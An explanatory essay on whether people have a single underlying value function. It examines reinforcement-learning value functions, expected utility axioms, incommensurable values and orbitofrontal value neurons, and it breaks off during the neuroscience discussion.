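# Do people have one underlying value function, with all their goals as proxies for it?

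## What the claim says

The claim is that each person has a single internal evaluation of how good things are, and that every goal, rule or measure the person can put into words is a stand-in for it. Economists, philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers have each contributed parts of the claim, mostly for their own purposes.

Suppose Ana walks 10,000 steps a day for her health. If her tracker shows 9,400 in the evening, she walks round the block again. Then she hurts her knee, and her physiotherapist tells her that long walks will make it worse. Within a few days she stops caring about her step count. She rests the knee and takes up swimming.

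According to the thesis, called the single-function claim from here on, all goals work the way Ana's step count did. The count was an explicit goal, an aim she could state. It was also a proxy, meaning that she pursued it because it stood for something that mattered more to her. When it no longer stood for that, it stopped motivating her.

Almost anyone would agree so far, but the next step is contentious. The single-function claim implies that health is a proxy too, because it is also a goal Ana can state. Suppose a doctor offers her a treatment that would add ten healthy years but leave her indifferent to her friends, and she hesitates. A defender of the claim will say she hesitates because "health" only approximated what she cares about, and the treatment is worse by her underlying evaluation than by the proxy. But another explanation is that Ana wants both health and her friends for their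 own sake, and the treatment makes her choose between them. Her hesitation would feel much the same either way, so examples like hers can illustrate the claim but can't establish it.

### Reward, value and utility

The term "value function" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or a program can improve its behaviour from feedback. This feedback, called the reward signal, is an immediate indication of good or bad. The learner uses it to update its value function, which is its estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action.

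The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives a small example in a set of lecture slides, *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026). A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese. The cheese delivers a reward, r = 1. Write V(s) for the value the mouse gives to the sound and V(s′) for the value of whatever lies ahead once the cheese has arrived. The mouse corrects its estimate by the gap between what it found and what it expected:

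δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s), and then new V(s) = old V(s) + δ.

If both values start at zero, the gap is 1 and the value of the sound rises to 1. The next time, the gap is [1 + 0] − 1 = 0, so the mouse has nothing left to learn. The sound now has value because it predicts food, even though the sound itself is not food.

Chess shows how much reward and value can differ. Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, with no reward for anything that happens before the end. White can capture the black queen, but only with the rook that guards White's back row, which lets a black rook move to that row and give checkmate. The capture brings no immediate reward or penalty, but it reduces the value of White's position to zero. A player who gives up a queen to force mate in three also gets no immediate reward, but the resulting position has a value close to 1.

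The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever used chess to explain why such estimates are useful, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). A player who blunders a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can start correcting the moves that led there, while a learner with only the final result would have to wait until the game ended.

In the single-function claim, "value function" has the looser meaning of a person's one internal evaluation, whatever it estimates. It need not estimate pleasure, and the claim does not imply that people are selfish, since Ana's evaluation could put her sister's health above her own.

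A utility function, by contrast, assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. If Ana prefers swimming to cycling and cycling to staying on the sofa, her utilities could be 3, 2 and 1 or, if only the order matters, 90, 12 and 5. Nothing in her head has to store these numbers, and an economist can assign them from her choices alone.

This thin notion of a utility function suits economists well, but it leaves out most of what the single-function claim is about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx describes a woman, Miriam, who gets a flu shot. A utility function can represent that she values being vaccinated and that she values being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. A program that treated her choice as a direct readout of reward would infer that she finds being vaccinated pleasant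 or good in itself, and would miss her interest in avoiding flu.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Kaj Sotala makes the related objection that a preference inferred directly from behavior is a black box, which yields a decision but hides the conflict, mistake or reason behind it. He cites a task in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, though they understand that this leaves them with two. Anyone who inferred utilities directly from their pointing would conclude that small children prefer fewer treats.

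### Means, ends and stand-ins

Something has instrumental value for a person who wants it for what it leads to, and terminal value for a person who wants it for its own sake. Hume's illustration, which de Font-Reaulx quotes, fits Ana's case. A man will say that he exercises to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If he is then asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give, so for Hume avoiding pain is an ultimate end.

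De Font-Reaulx turns such chains into arithmetic. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o), which is whatever it is worth in itself, plus its impact on each further outcome x that the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

The impact of o on x is the difference between the value the person expects from x if o happens and the value expected if o does not happen. When x is simply a matter of yes or no, the expression reduces to

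Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)],

where P is the person's own estimate of probability. In words: how much x matters, times how much difference o makes to its chances.

Here are some invented numbers for Ana. Being healthy at seventy is worth 100 to her, and being unhealthy is worth 0. Before the injury, she thinks her chance of good health is 70% if she walks her 10,000 steps and 60% if she doesn't. Leaving aside any enjoyment of the walks themselves, the daily walk is worth 100 × 0.10 = 10. After the injury, she thinks walking that far would cut her chance to 50%, against 60% if she rests, so the same walk is worth −10. She cares about the same things as before, but a change in one belief has turned the goal from something worth pursuing into something to avoid. This would happen whether or not Ana consciously did the sum.

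Proxies overlap with means but are not the same. A vaccination is a means to avoiding flu because it causes the protection. Ana's step count is a proxy for exercise, but the count itself doesn't improve her health. If her dog wore the tracker, the count would rise and she would be no healthier. Chess beginners learn a similar proxy when they are taught to count a queen as nine points and a rook as five. A higher point count usually goes along with winning, but in the position above, taking the queen would raise White's count and lose the game.

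Hume's chain ends in a goal the man can name, avoiding pain. The single-function claim implies that no chain ends in a goal anyone can name, because even the last stated goal describes something else, and may describe it wrongly. De Font-Reaulx comes close to this in his 2026 slides, where he writes that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop".

### Four claims in one

The single-function claim runs together four statements that can be true or false separately:

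1. People compare unlike options on one scale.
2. One evaluator, meaning one process in the mind that assigns value, produces the values on that scale.
3. People hold every explicit goal as a proxy, and a goal loses its pull once it stops serving what it stands for.
4. The internal evaluation has authority, so that a goal which conflicts with it ought to give way.

The most modest of these claims is that people value different things on a common scale. On this view, Ana can decide between a swim, dinner with her sister and an evening's overtime because something in her measures all three in the same units. Neuroscientists call this a "common currency".

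But a common scale does not require a single evaluator. At a fish auction, crates of cod and crab both get prices in pounds, so anyone can compare them, but no one person sets those prices. They result from bids by forty buyers with different customers to supply, and if the hotel buyers stay away one morning, the price of crab drops. A mind could work in a similar way. Habit and deliberate planning might each assign values to Ana's options for the evening, in the same units, with the highest value determining what she does. Her choices would then fit on one scale, but her goals would not be proxies for any single evaluation. What she "really" values might even depend on which of these processes were active at the time.

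Even if people have one evaluator, it doesn't follow that every goal is a proxy. Tom also began walking for his health, and he now has a streak of 900 days. When he hurts his knee, he hears the same advice as Ana, but he limps round the block at eleven at night to save the streak. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, gives that name to cases like this, in which a simplified, usually numerical version of a person's values comes to dominate their practical reasoning. Fitbit step counts are among his examples. He explicitly leaves out people like Ana, who use a measure as a proxy and keep it under review. Tom may well have a single evaluator that weighs the streak against the pain and favors the streak, but he would still value the streak for itself rather than as a proxy.

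The claim that all goals are proxies has content only if there is some way to find out what a goal stands for before seeing whether the person gives it up. A defender can reply that Tom's streak has become a proxy for something new, such as his picture of himself as a disciplined man, and that may be right. But if the defender can propose a new hidden value whenever someone clings to a goal, no behaviour could ever count against the claim.

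Unlike the other statements, the one about authority concerns what people ought to do. Sotala borrows a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, of a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Suppose his stated goal is to stay clean, but by evening the craving outweighs it. His goal has stopped motivating him, just as Ana's step count stopped motivating her. Hardly anyone would conclude that he should give up trying to stay clean. If a strong internal valuation can overrule a stated goal in both cases but should do so in only one, its strength can't be what gives it authority.

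The natural answer is that the craving is a misleading sign of what the addict values. De Font-Reaulx likens artificially produced reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know where it comes from. I think this is a defender's best reply, but it makes a corrected evaluation the authority on what someone values, so somebody has to say what counts as a correction. One commenter on the essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* points out that some users say a drug hacks their reward system, while others say that they like it and that it's awesome. Ordinary mistakes raise the same difficulty. De Font-Reaulx imagines a smoker who values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health, and leaves open whether a machine built to serve him should help him smoke or serve the wish he would have if he knew the facts.

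A person's goals could also all be proxies without a single value function. If someone had two evaluators, some goals could be proxies for one and the rest for the other. Evidence of several evaluators would therefore refute the idea of a single function, but not the idea that goals are proxies.

### Who holds it

The single-function claim has no standard statement, but three writers come closest to making it. De Font-Reaulx holds that every motivation aims at one hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. Sotala defines human values as concepts that encode the brain's value function. Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, argues that one signal in the brain, valence, settles whether a thought turns into action. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* distinguishes a person's actual values from the person's own estimates of them, a distinction the claim depends on.

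None of them accepts the whole claim. Sotala thinks that people come to value these concepts for their own sake, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every goal is a proxy. De Font-Reaulx defines his hidden quantity by its role in steering motivation, and treats it as a separate question whether anything in the world makes a person's valuations accurate.

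## What choices can show about a person's values

Ana's preferences for swimming over cycling and for cycling over the sofa showed only the order of her utilities. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences among gambles can show much more. Their theorem places all of a consistent chooser's options on a single scale, so people can easily mistake it for a proof that the chooser has a single value function.

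### The utility theorem

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* concerns a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Someone offers her either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery ticket, which will send her to Cardiff if she wins and to Amsterdam if she loses. With a tiny chance of winning she would take Bangkok, and with a near-certain win she would take the ticket. Suppose she finds the two equally attractive when the chance of winning is 3/4. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok's utility is then

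(3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4.

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff were 5, Bangkok would be 4, still three-quarters of the way up the scale.

This method takes for granted that she judges a lottery by its expected utility, meaning the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that from four conditions, or axioms, on her preferences:

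1. Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
3. Continuity: when she ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
4. Independence: if she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam to a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam. The same holds for any other odds and any other third option.

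Her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. If the traveller also preferred Amsterdam to Cardiff, she would pay a little to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, a little more to swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and a little more to get back to Amsterdam.

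Continuity is more doubtful, because someone might really hold that one value trumps another, so that any amount of the first outweighs every amount of the second. A woman who would never accept any risk of breaking a promise in return for money can rank all her options, but no gamble that includes a broken promise is exactly as good to her as keeping it for nothing, so she has no utility function of this kind. Many people also feel that no odds would make them risk their lives for $10, but their choices don't fit that feeling, since they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

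People often violate independence too. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the 1950s that shows how. In the encyclopedia's version, a random draw picks one of a hundred tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| First choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
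| Second choice, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Within each choice, both options pay the same in the last column, so that column makes no difference, and without it the two choices are identical. If u stands for utility, the first preference implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0). The second implies that it is smaller, so no assignment of utilities can satisfy both.

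These people could still have a single internal evaluator, perhaps one that adds a special penalty for ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed $2,400, so violating the axioms does not show that a mind contains several evaluators.

### From consistent choices to a mind

Obeying the axioms of decision theory also doesn't show that an agent has a utility function inside it. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that a cash machine fits the description of a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, though there is no teller inside it. Similarly, the utilities an economist infers from Ana's choices can describe those choices without existing in her mind.

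Meacham and Weisberg also imagine that Sherlock Holmes takes a blow to the head and wakes up with all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires, while his preferences, by which they mean his dispositions to act, stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger, but he still acts in ways that keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, since they depend only on his preferences, but these utilities no longer describe what he wants. Such a mismatch between desires and choices may be impossible in a real mind, but that is a psychological claim that the theorem does not support. They think the evidence is against a very tight connection between the two. For instance, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

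A less fanciful case goes back to the idea of habit and planning as separate evaluators. Suppose Ana does whatever has the highest total of their two values:

| | Habit | Planning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Dinner with her sister | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Overtime | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If each evaluator values a gamble at the average value of its prizes, the totals will behave the same way, so Ana's choices will satisfy all four axioms. An economist who watched her long enough could recover the last column, except for the choice of zero and unit. But neither evaluator ranks her options in that order. Habit puts dinner first, and planning puts it last.

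Someone who chooses by a simple rule could also look as if she were weighing everything up. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, cite a demonstration by Steven Piantadosi and Benjamin Hayden that many utility-based models of choice between two options make the same predictions as a short-cut in which the chooser considers only the attribute, such as price, that varies most between the options.

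Even a perfectly accurate utility function would leave out how good a person thinks their options are, which is part of what the single-function claim is about. Two travellers might rank the same holidays and gambles in the same way, and so have the same utilities, even though one thinks Cardiff would be wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad choice. An internal evaluation of how good things are ought to differ between them.

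Economists typically accept these limits because they regard utilities as a summary of a person's preferences, whereas philosophers typically regard utilities as psychologically real. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that the philosophers' reading is better for describing how people decide, but that theories of how they ought to decide need the economists' reading. In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, Thoma (2021) sides with the economists even when the aim is to explain choices by people's beliefs and desires. The single-function claim requires utilities to be psychologically real, so its defenders need evidence from outside the theorem.

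### The small-improvement argument

So far Ana and the traveller have been able to compare all their options, as completeness requires. If "preferring" an option just means choosing it, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to choose will choose something. If it means judging that option better, completeness is much less obvious. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between making two more people literate and enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. A person might be unable to say which is better, but also unwilling to call them equal.

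The philosopher Joseph Raz describes someone who could have an equally successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinetist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the argument that philosophers have built on cases like his, in a version due to Ruth Chang. Call the legal career A, the musical career B, and a slightly better legal career A+. The argument runs:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
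2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A is not better than B, not worse than B and not equally good.

The second premise is hard to deny. A+ could be the same job at a firm with more free legal work for the poor and a staff choir. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which rules out a tie. If A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would also be better than B, and the choir would be enough to settle which career to choose. Most people who are torn between law and music don't think a choir would settle it. The first premise is that neither career is better, which is a stronger claim than that the person can't tell which one is.

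Suppose the person has two value functions, one for service to other people and one for art, and no exchange rate between them. Legal career A scores 10 for service and 4 for art, legal career A+ scores 11 and 5, and musical career B scores 5 and 9. Without an exchange rate, one career ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on both values and higher on at least one. A+ therefore ranks above A, but neither ranks above or below B, because both score higher than B on service and lower on art.

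Now give the person an exchange rate, by putting a weight w on service and 1 − w on art. The three careers are worth

A = 4 + 6w, B = 9 − 4w, A+ = 5 + 6w.

With equal weights, A and B tie at 7 and A+ scores 8. If w is below 0.4, B beats both legal careers, A and A+. If w is above 0.5, both beat B. In between, B beats A but loses to A+. No weight makes A and B tie without also making A+ better than B. The same is true of any method that gives each career a single number, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. So anyone who accepts all three premises must reject the idea that one number captures how good each career is.

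### Uncertainty, vagueness and parity

Defenders of a single function can reject the first premise. The philosopher Donald Regan holds that of any two things, described fully enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value, and that people can be wrong or unsure about which. In the example, the person might have a definite weight for service but know only that it lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.3, B beats A+ by 7.8 to 6.8. At 0.7, A+ beats B by 9.2 to 6.2. She can be certain that A+ is better than A, because that holds at every weight, and still not know whether A+ is better than B. A single value function that she only partly knows would therefore explain all her hesitation.

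Another reply is that there is no exact weight to discover, because "better" is vague, as "bald" is. The philosopher John Broome imagines comparing one musical career with a range of legal careers, from dreadful to superb. The musical career is clearly better than the worst legal careers and clearly worse than the best. In between, there may be a zone where neither is clearly better. Raz thinks it is false that either career is better in such cases, and also false that they are equal. Broome thinks it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. James Griffin also treats these cases as vague, but Broome reads him as saying that the zone is narrow and unimportant. Broome argues that it could be wide and matter a good deal.

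A defender of the single-function view can say that the function is vague. But if it is too vague to settle choices as large as which career to follow, something else has to settle them, perhaps the person's mood that week or what her friends are doing.

Chang thinks the careers are comparable, and that besides being better than, worse than or equally as good as another thing, something can be "on a par" with it. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems less creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be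 comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

To resist Chang's argument, someone would have to deny her principle that a single point can't make the difference to whether two careers can be ranked. If A's service score falls one point at a time from (10, 4), it reaches (6, 4), where the musical career is behind on service but ahead on art, so there is no ranking without an exchange rate. One point lower, at (5, 4), the musical career is level on service and still ahead on art, so it is better. That single point has made the difference. Chang's principle has intuitive appeal, but her reasoning has the same form as the old puzzle in which taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. Someone could suspect that her argument goes wrong in the same way.

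Parity can't be represented as equality on a single scale. A can be on a par with B, and B with A+, even though A+ is better than A. If parity meant having equal values, A and A+ would have equal values too. So if Chang is right, people can compare everything they care about and still have no scale that gives each option one value.

### Telling the readings apart by choice

A single forced choice between law and music can't show which of these accounts is right, because each allows the person to pick either one. Adding a small bonus to one option is more informative. If she is indifferent between law and music, she should immediately choose law with the bonus over music. If she still hesitates, the original options weren't equally valuable to her.

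Stéphane Deparis and colleagues let people report this kind of difficulty directly, in experiments that Walasek and Brown describe. Participants chose between apartments that differed in rent and in distance from the city centre. Some could answer that they preferred one apartment, that they were indifferent, or that they "cannot compare" the two. They answered "cannot compare" almost 20% of the time, in cases where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. So people who appear indifferent in ordinary choice data sometimes aren't. But a participant with one value function might also have answered "cannot compare" because they found the function hard to consult.

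More experience could help separate uncertainty from the other readings. If the would-be lawyer doesn't know how much she cares about art, a year in an orchestra should teach her something about that, and her choices should settle. If she still wavers after years of both law and music, ignorance becomes a poor explanation. But a year in an orchestra could also make her care more about music. Her choices would settle in that case too, even though there was no earlier fact about her values for her to discover.

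No choice seems able to distinguish vagueness from parity, or either of them from a plain absence of ranking. All three predict firm choices at the ends of Broome's line and hesitation in the middle that small improvements don't end. They differ on whether the sentence "A is better than B" is false or merely indeterminate, and on what other comparison might hold.

People with incomplete values can also choose as if their values were complete. If neither legal career is ranked against the musical one, a person might swap A+ for B, and later B for A, and end up with a career she regards as worse than the one she gave up. To avoid this, she could adopt a policy of counting service and art equally. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, think a rational person's incomplete preferences should at least allow some consistent completion of this sort. Under this policy, her choices would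 fit a single utility function, but she would have chosen the equal weighting to avoid bad trades, and an observer couldn't tell whether she had always held it.

### One value at a time

Walasek and Brown think that incommensurable values, meaning values with no common scale, come up constantly in everyday choices. On their account, people compare options only with respect to a "covering value", a common measure that applies in just one context. Their example is a university choosing between two candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of research citations) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. Walasek and Brown deny that there is any further quantity, such as "academic quality", in which 22 points of h-index could outweigh three points of teaching.

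Trade-offs are possible within a covering value. For example, extraversion and conscientiousness might both make someone a better teacher, so plenty of one could make up for a lack of the other. The two traits would have different weights if the selectors wanted a researcher. A covering value can also change with a person's state. Someone might choose sorbet when she is thirsty and fries when she is hungry, but in Walasek and Brown's view this doesn't show that she measures thirst and hunger on the same scale.

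It doesn't show the opposite either. A value function can take a person's state as one of its inputs, so that sorbet is worth more when she is thirsty. The accounts come apart only when two covering values matter at once. If there is no exchange rate, Walasek and Brown argue, people have to pick one value to decide by or count how many values each option wins on. Counting has a surprising consequence, which they illustrate with three apartments that someone has ranked on size, location and rent:

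| | Size | Location | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | second | best | worst |
| Apartment 2 | worst | second | best |
| Apartment 3 | best | worst | second |

Suppose a person compares apartments two at a time on location, size and rent, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, and apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent. But apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size, so the preferences run in a circle, and no utility function can represent them. Majority voting can produce the same kind of circle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking can always avoid such inconsistency while meeting a few modest conditions. Walasek and Brown apply his theorem to a single mind, with values in place of voters. If each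 value only ranks the options, some inconsistency is inevitable, and Walasek and Brown think this explains many of the preference reversals that psychologists have found in the laboratory.

Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, so they argue that familiar findings are less puzzling if there is no common scale. People give erratic answers when asked to put a figure on punitive damages without being given a scale. Ivo Vlaev and colleagues found that the amount people paid for relief from pain depended strongly on how much money they had available. Walasek and Brown say that converting pain into money should be trivial for people with a common scale. That seems too quick, because a poor person gives up more by parting with £10 than a rich person does, so even someone with a perfectly stable scale might pay more when she has more to spend. The finding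 is evidence against a common scale only if the extra money was too little to have that effect. Erratic answers could also come from people who have a scale but have never practised converting it into dollars.

Their evidence from research on well-being is also open to both readings. Statistical analysis of people's ratings of their own well-being typically finds at least three components, and income predicts how satisfied people are with their lives but not how happy they feel from day to day. In other studies, people sometimes choose options that they don't expect to make them happiest. These findings make it unlikely that a single feeling of happiness determines every choice. But the components also share a statistical core, and as Walasek and Brown acknowledge, they may be unrelated to how people choose. A person could also have a single value function that doesn't correspond to happiness.

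A case from the psychologist Jonathan Baron seems to favour a common scale. A pregnant woman has a dangerous brain infection, and the treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. She accepts it without hesitation, although her own health and her pregnancy might look like incommensurable values. Walasek and Brown reply that she could be following a rule that involves no trade-off, such as ignoring any risk below a certain size. They are right that one easy choice can't rule this out. But suppose the risk were one in a thousand, then one in ten, then one in two. If the risk at which she began to hesitate rose with the severity of the infection, her rule would work much like an exchange rate between her health and her pregnancy.

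Walasek and Brown don't explain what determines whether the selectors decide by research or by teaching, and this is the gap that matters most for the single-function claim. If the selectors judge which of the two matters more, they are still using a common scale, only to compare the values rather than the candidates. Walasek and Brown recognize the difficulty and say that any order of priority among covering values must come about "in some other way". That could happen, for instance if the selectors decided by whichever value someone mentioned last, but Walasek and Brown don't show that it does. They also leave out gambles, on the grounds that lotteries are unlike everyday choices. The utility theorem gets its scale from gambles, so their argument doesn't challenge the theorem. But if lotteries are unlike everyday choices, it is also harder to use the theorem as a guide to how people choose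 an apartment.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward.

If a goal is just a pattern of behaviour, the hypothesis is trivially true, and proving it takes no axioms. As *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes, one can assign a reward of +1 to every action that fits the pattern and −1 to every other action. If the pattern is Tom's daily walk, he gains a point each day he walks and loses one each day he doesn't. These rewards would fit his behaviour perfectly but wouldn't explain it.

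Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make the hypothesis substantial by treating goals as preferences among possible histories, or sequences of events. If those preferences satisfy the four axioms of the utility theorem, there is an easy way to define a reward. The reward for each event is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened before, and a learner might need a complete memory to work it out. For the reward to depend only on the latest event, a fifth axiom has to hold. Adding the same event to the beginning of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by some factor from 0 to 1. Utility then takes the form

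u(event, then history) = r(event) + γ(event) × u(history),

where r is the reward for the event and γ is the factor.

A taste for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose Ana wants pasta on Tuesday if she had fish on Monday, and fish if she had pasta. Monday's dinner then reverses her preference about Tuesday's, but multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 can only shrink or erase a difference. So no fixed rewards for fish and pasta will produce her preferences. Including Monday's dinner in the description of Tuesday solves this, because the reward can then be given for changing dishes.

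Bowling and colleagues prove that, on their definitions, the hypothesis holds if and only if all five axioms hold. They don't think evidence of human irrationality counts against the hypothesis, because a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. For the same reason, their result can't show that people's goals are coherent.

Goals that include limits can also violate the axioms. Suppose a designer wants a driverless taxi to be as fast as possible, provided that its average safety stays above a certain level. A plan that is too dangerous by itself may become acceptable when the taxi alternates it with a very safe one. The designer's preference between two plans can therefore change when each is mixed with the same third plan, which violates independence. Several rewards together can express more goals than a single reward can, but *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification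 Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof by Shuwa Miura that even several rewards can't express every goal.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to the hypothesis because a reward function must rank every pair of experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, or treat them as exactly equal. They argue that expressing a goal as a reward therefore rules out incomparable and incommensurable values. They don't propose abandoning rewards, but they want researchers to recognize this limitation and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

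A reward function can't represent incomparable options. If it scored a legal and a musical career as equal, the smallest improvement to either would decide between them, which isn't so when the two are incomparable. Incommensurable values don't rule out a reward function. Someone might rank every walk against every breakfast, sometimes for her health and sometimes for the company. As long as her rankings satisfied the axioms, a reward function would fit them, even though she wasn't measuring a single value.

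## Whether the brain values different things on one scale

Choices alone can't show whether someone values a walk and a breakfast on the same scale, so neuroscientists have looked for evidence of one in the brain. Their common-currency hypothesis is that the brain gives each option a value on a single scale and then compares the values.

Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, points out that researchers use "common currency" for both a quantity that describes a pattern in an animal's choices and a quantity that helps produce those choices. One of his examples is the giant sea slug, which eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them. A laying slug releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it leaves its eggs alone without weighing them against other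 food. An observer could still describe this behavior by giving the slug's own eggs a lower value than other food.

Some patterns of behaviour suggest a single scale more strongly. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between something to taste and electrical brain stimulation, which rats find rewarding. The rats treated a combination of the two as worth roughly the sum of its parts. A ranking alone gives no reason to expect this, because positions in a ranking can't be meaningfully added. Shizgal and Conover inferred that an animal must represent both rewards on one internal dimension.

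### Neurons that track value

More direct evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. Researchers infer how much an animal values each option from its choices, then look for neurons whose firing rises or falls with that value.

In 2006, the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported such neurons in macaque monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts. Harvard University's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains how they measured value. A monkey that generally prefers grape juice to apple juice might choose one unit of grape over three of apple only half the time. To that monkey, one unit of grape is worth three of apple.

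Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, describes the three groups of neurons that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found:

- Offer value cells respond to the value of one particular juice on offer, such as the grape.
- Chosen value cells respond to the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses.
- Chosen juice cells respond to which juice the monkey chooses, whatever the amount.

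Chosen value cells give the best evidence for a common scale. An offer value cell for grape juice fires more when more grape juice is on offer, but so would a cell that only measured the amount. A chosen value cell responds about as strongly to one drop of grape juice as to three drops of apple juice, if the monkey is equally likely to choose either. Neither the type of juice nor the amount can explain this by itself.

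Appetite is another way to separate value from amount, because a monkey can tire of a juice while the drops stay the same size. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) had monkeys choose between bundles that each contained two rewards. As the monkeys consumed the rewards, their choices showed that some rewards were losing value faster than others, and the responses of orbitofrontal neurons changed in line with those values.

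Two juices are much more alike than a legal and a musical career, so a scale for juices might not extend to everything an animal cares about. The evidence for a wider scale comes mostly from human brain imaging. Reviews by Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher in 2012, and by Oscar Bartra and colleagues in 2013, are standard sources for the view that the orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex represent the value of many different goods. But a scanner measures changes in blood flow across blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. One set of neurons in a block could respond to food and another to money, each on its own scale, and the block would still become more active whenever the person saw something they wanted.

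### Whether the scale stays the same

Hayden and Niv (2021) give the most thorough critique of the hypothesis in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They take the hypothesis to mean that value is cardinal, so each option has a definite amount of it rather than just a rank, and that this amount doesn't depend on what else is available.

In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) tested this by offering three juices, A, B and C, in pairs and in a mixed order. Cells that responded to the value of B typically responded the same way whether the alternative was A or C.

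An earlier experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz had given the opposite result. Neurons responded more weakly to an option when the alternative was better than when it was worse. According to Hayden and Niv, most findings since then also show that the response depends on the alternatives. Studies that present two options in sequence support this too. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) reports that when the second option appears, many neurons respond to the difference in value between the two. Hayden and Niv suspect that such neurons reflect which option an animal prefers. If so, their firing results from comparing the options and can't be what the animal compares.

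A defender can explain some of these results by range adaptation. A neuron can fire only so fast, and value neurons adjust their firing rates to cover the range of values currently on offer. The same option can therefore produce a lower firing rate when better options are available. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this explanation but think it simpler to suppose that the neurons reflect preference.

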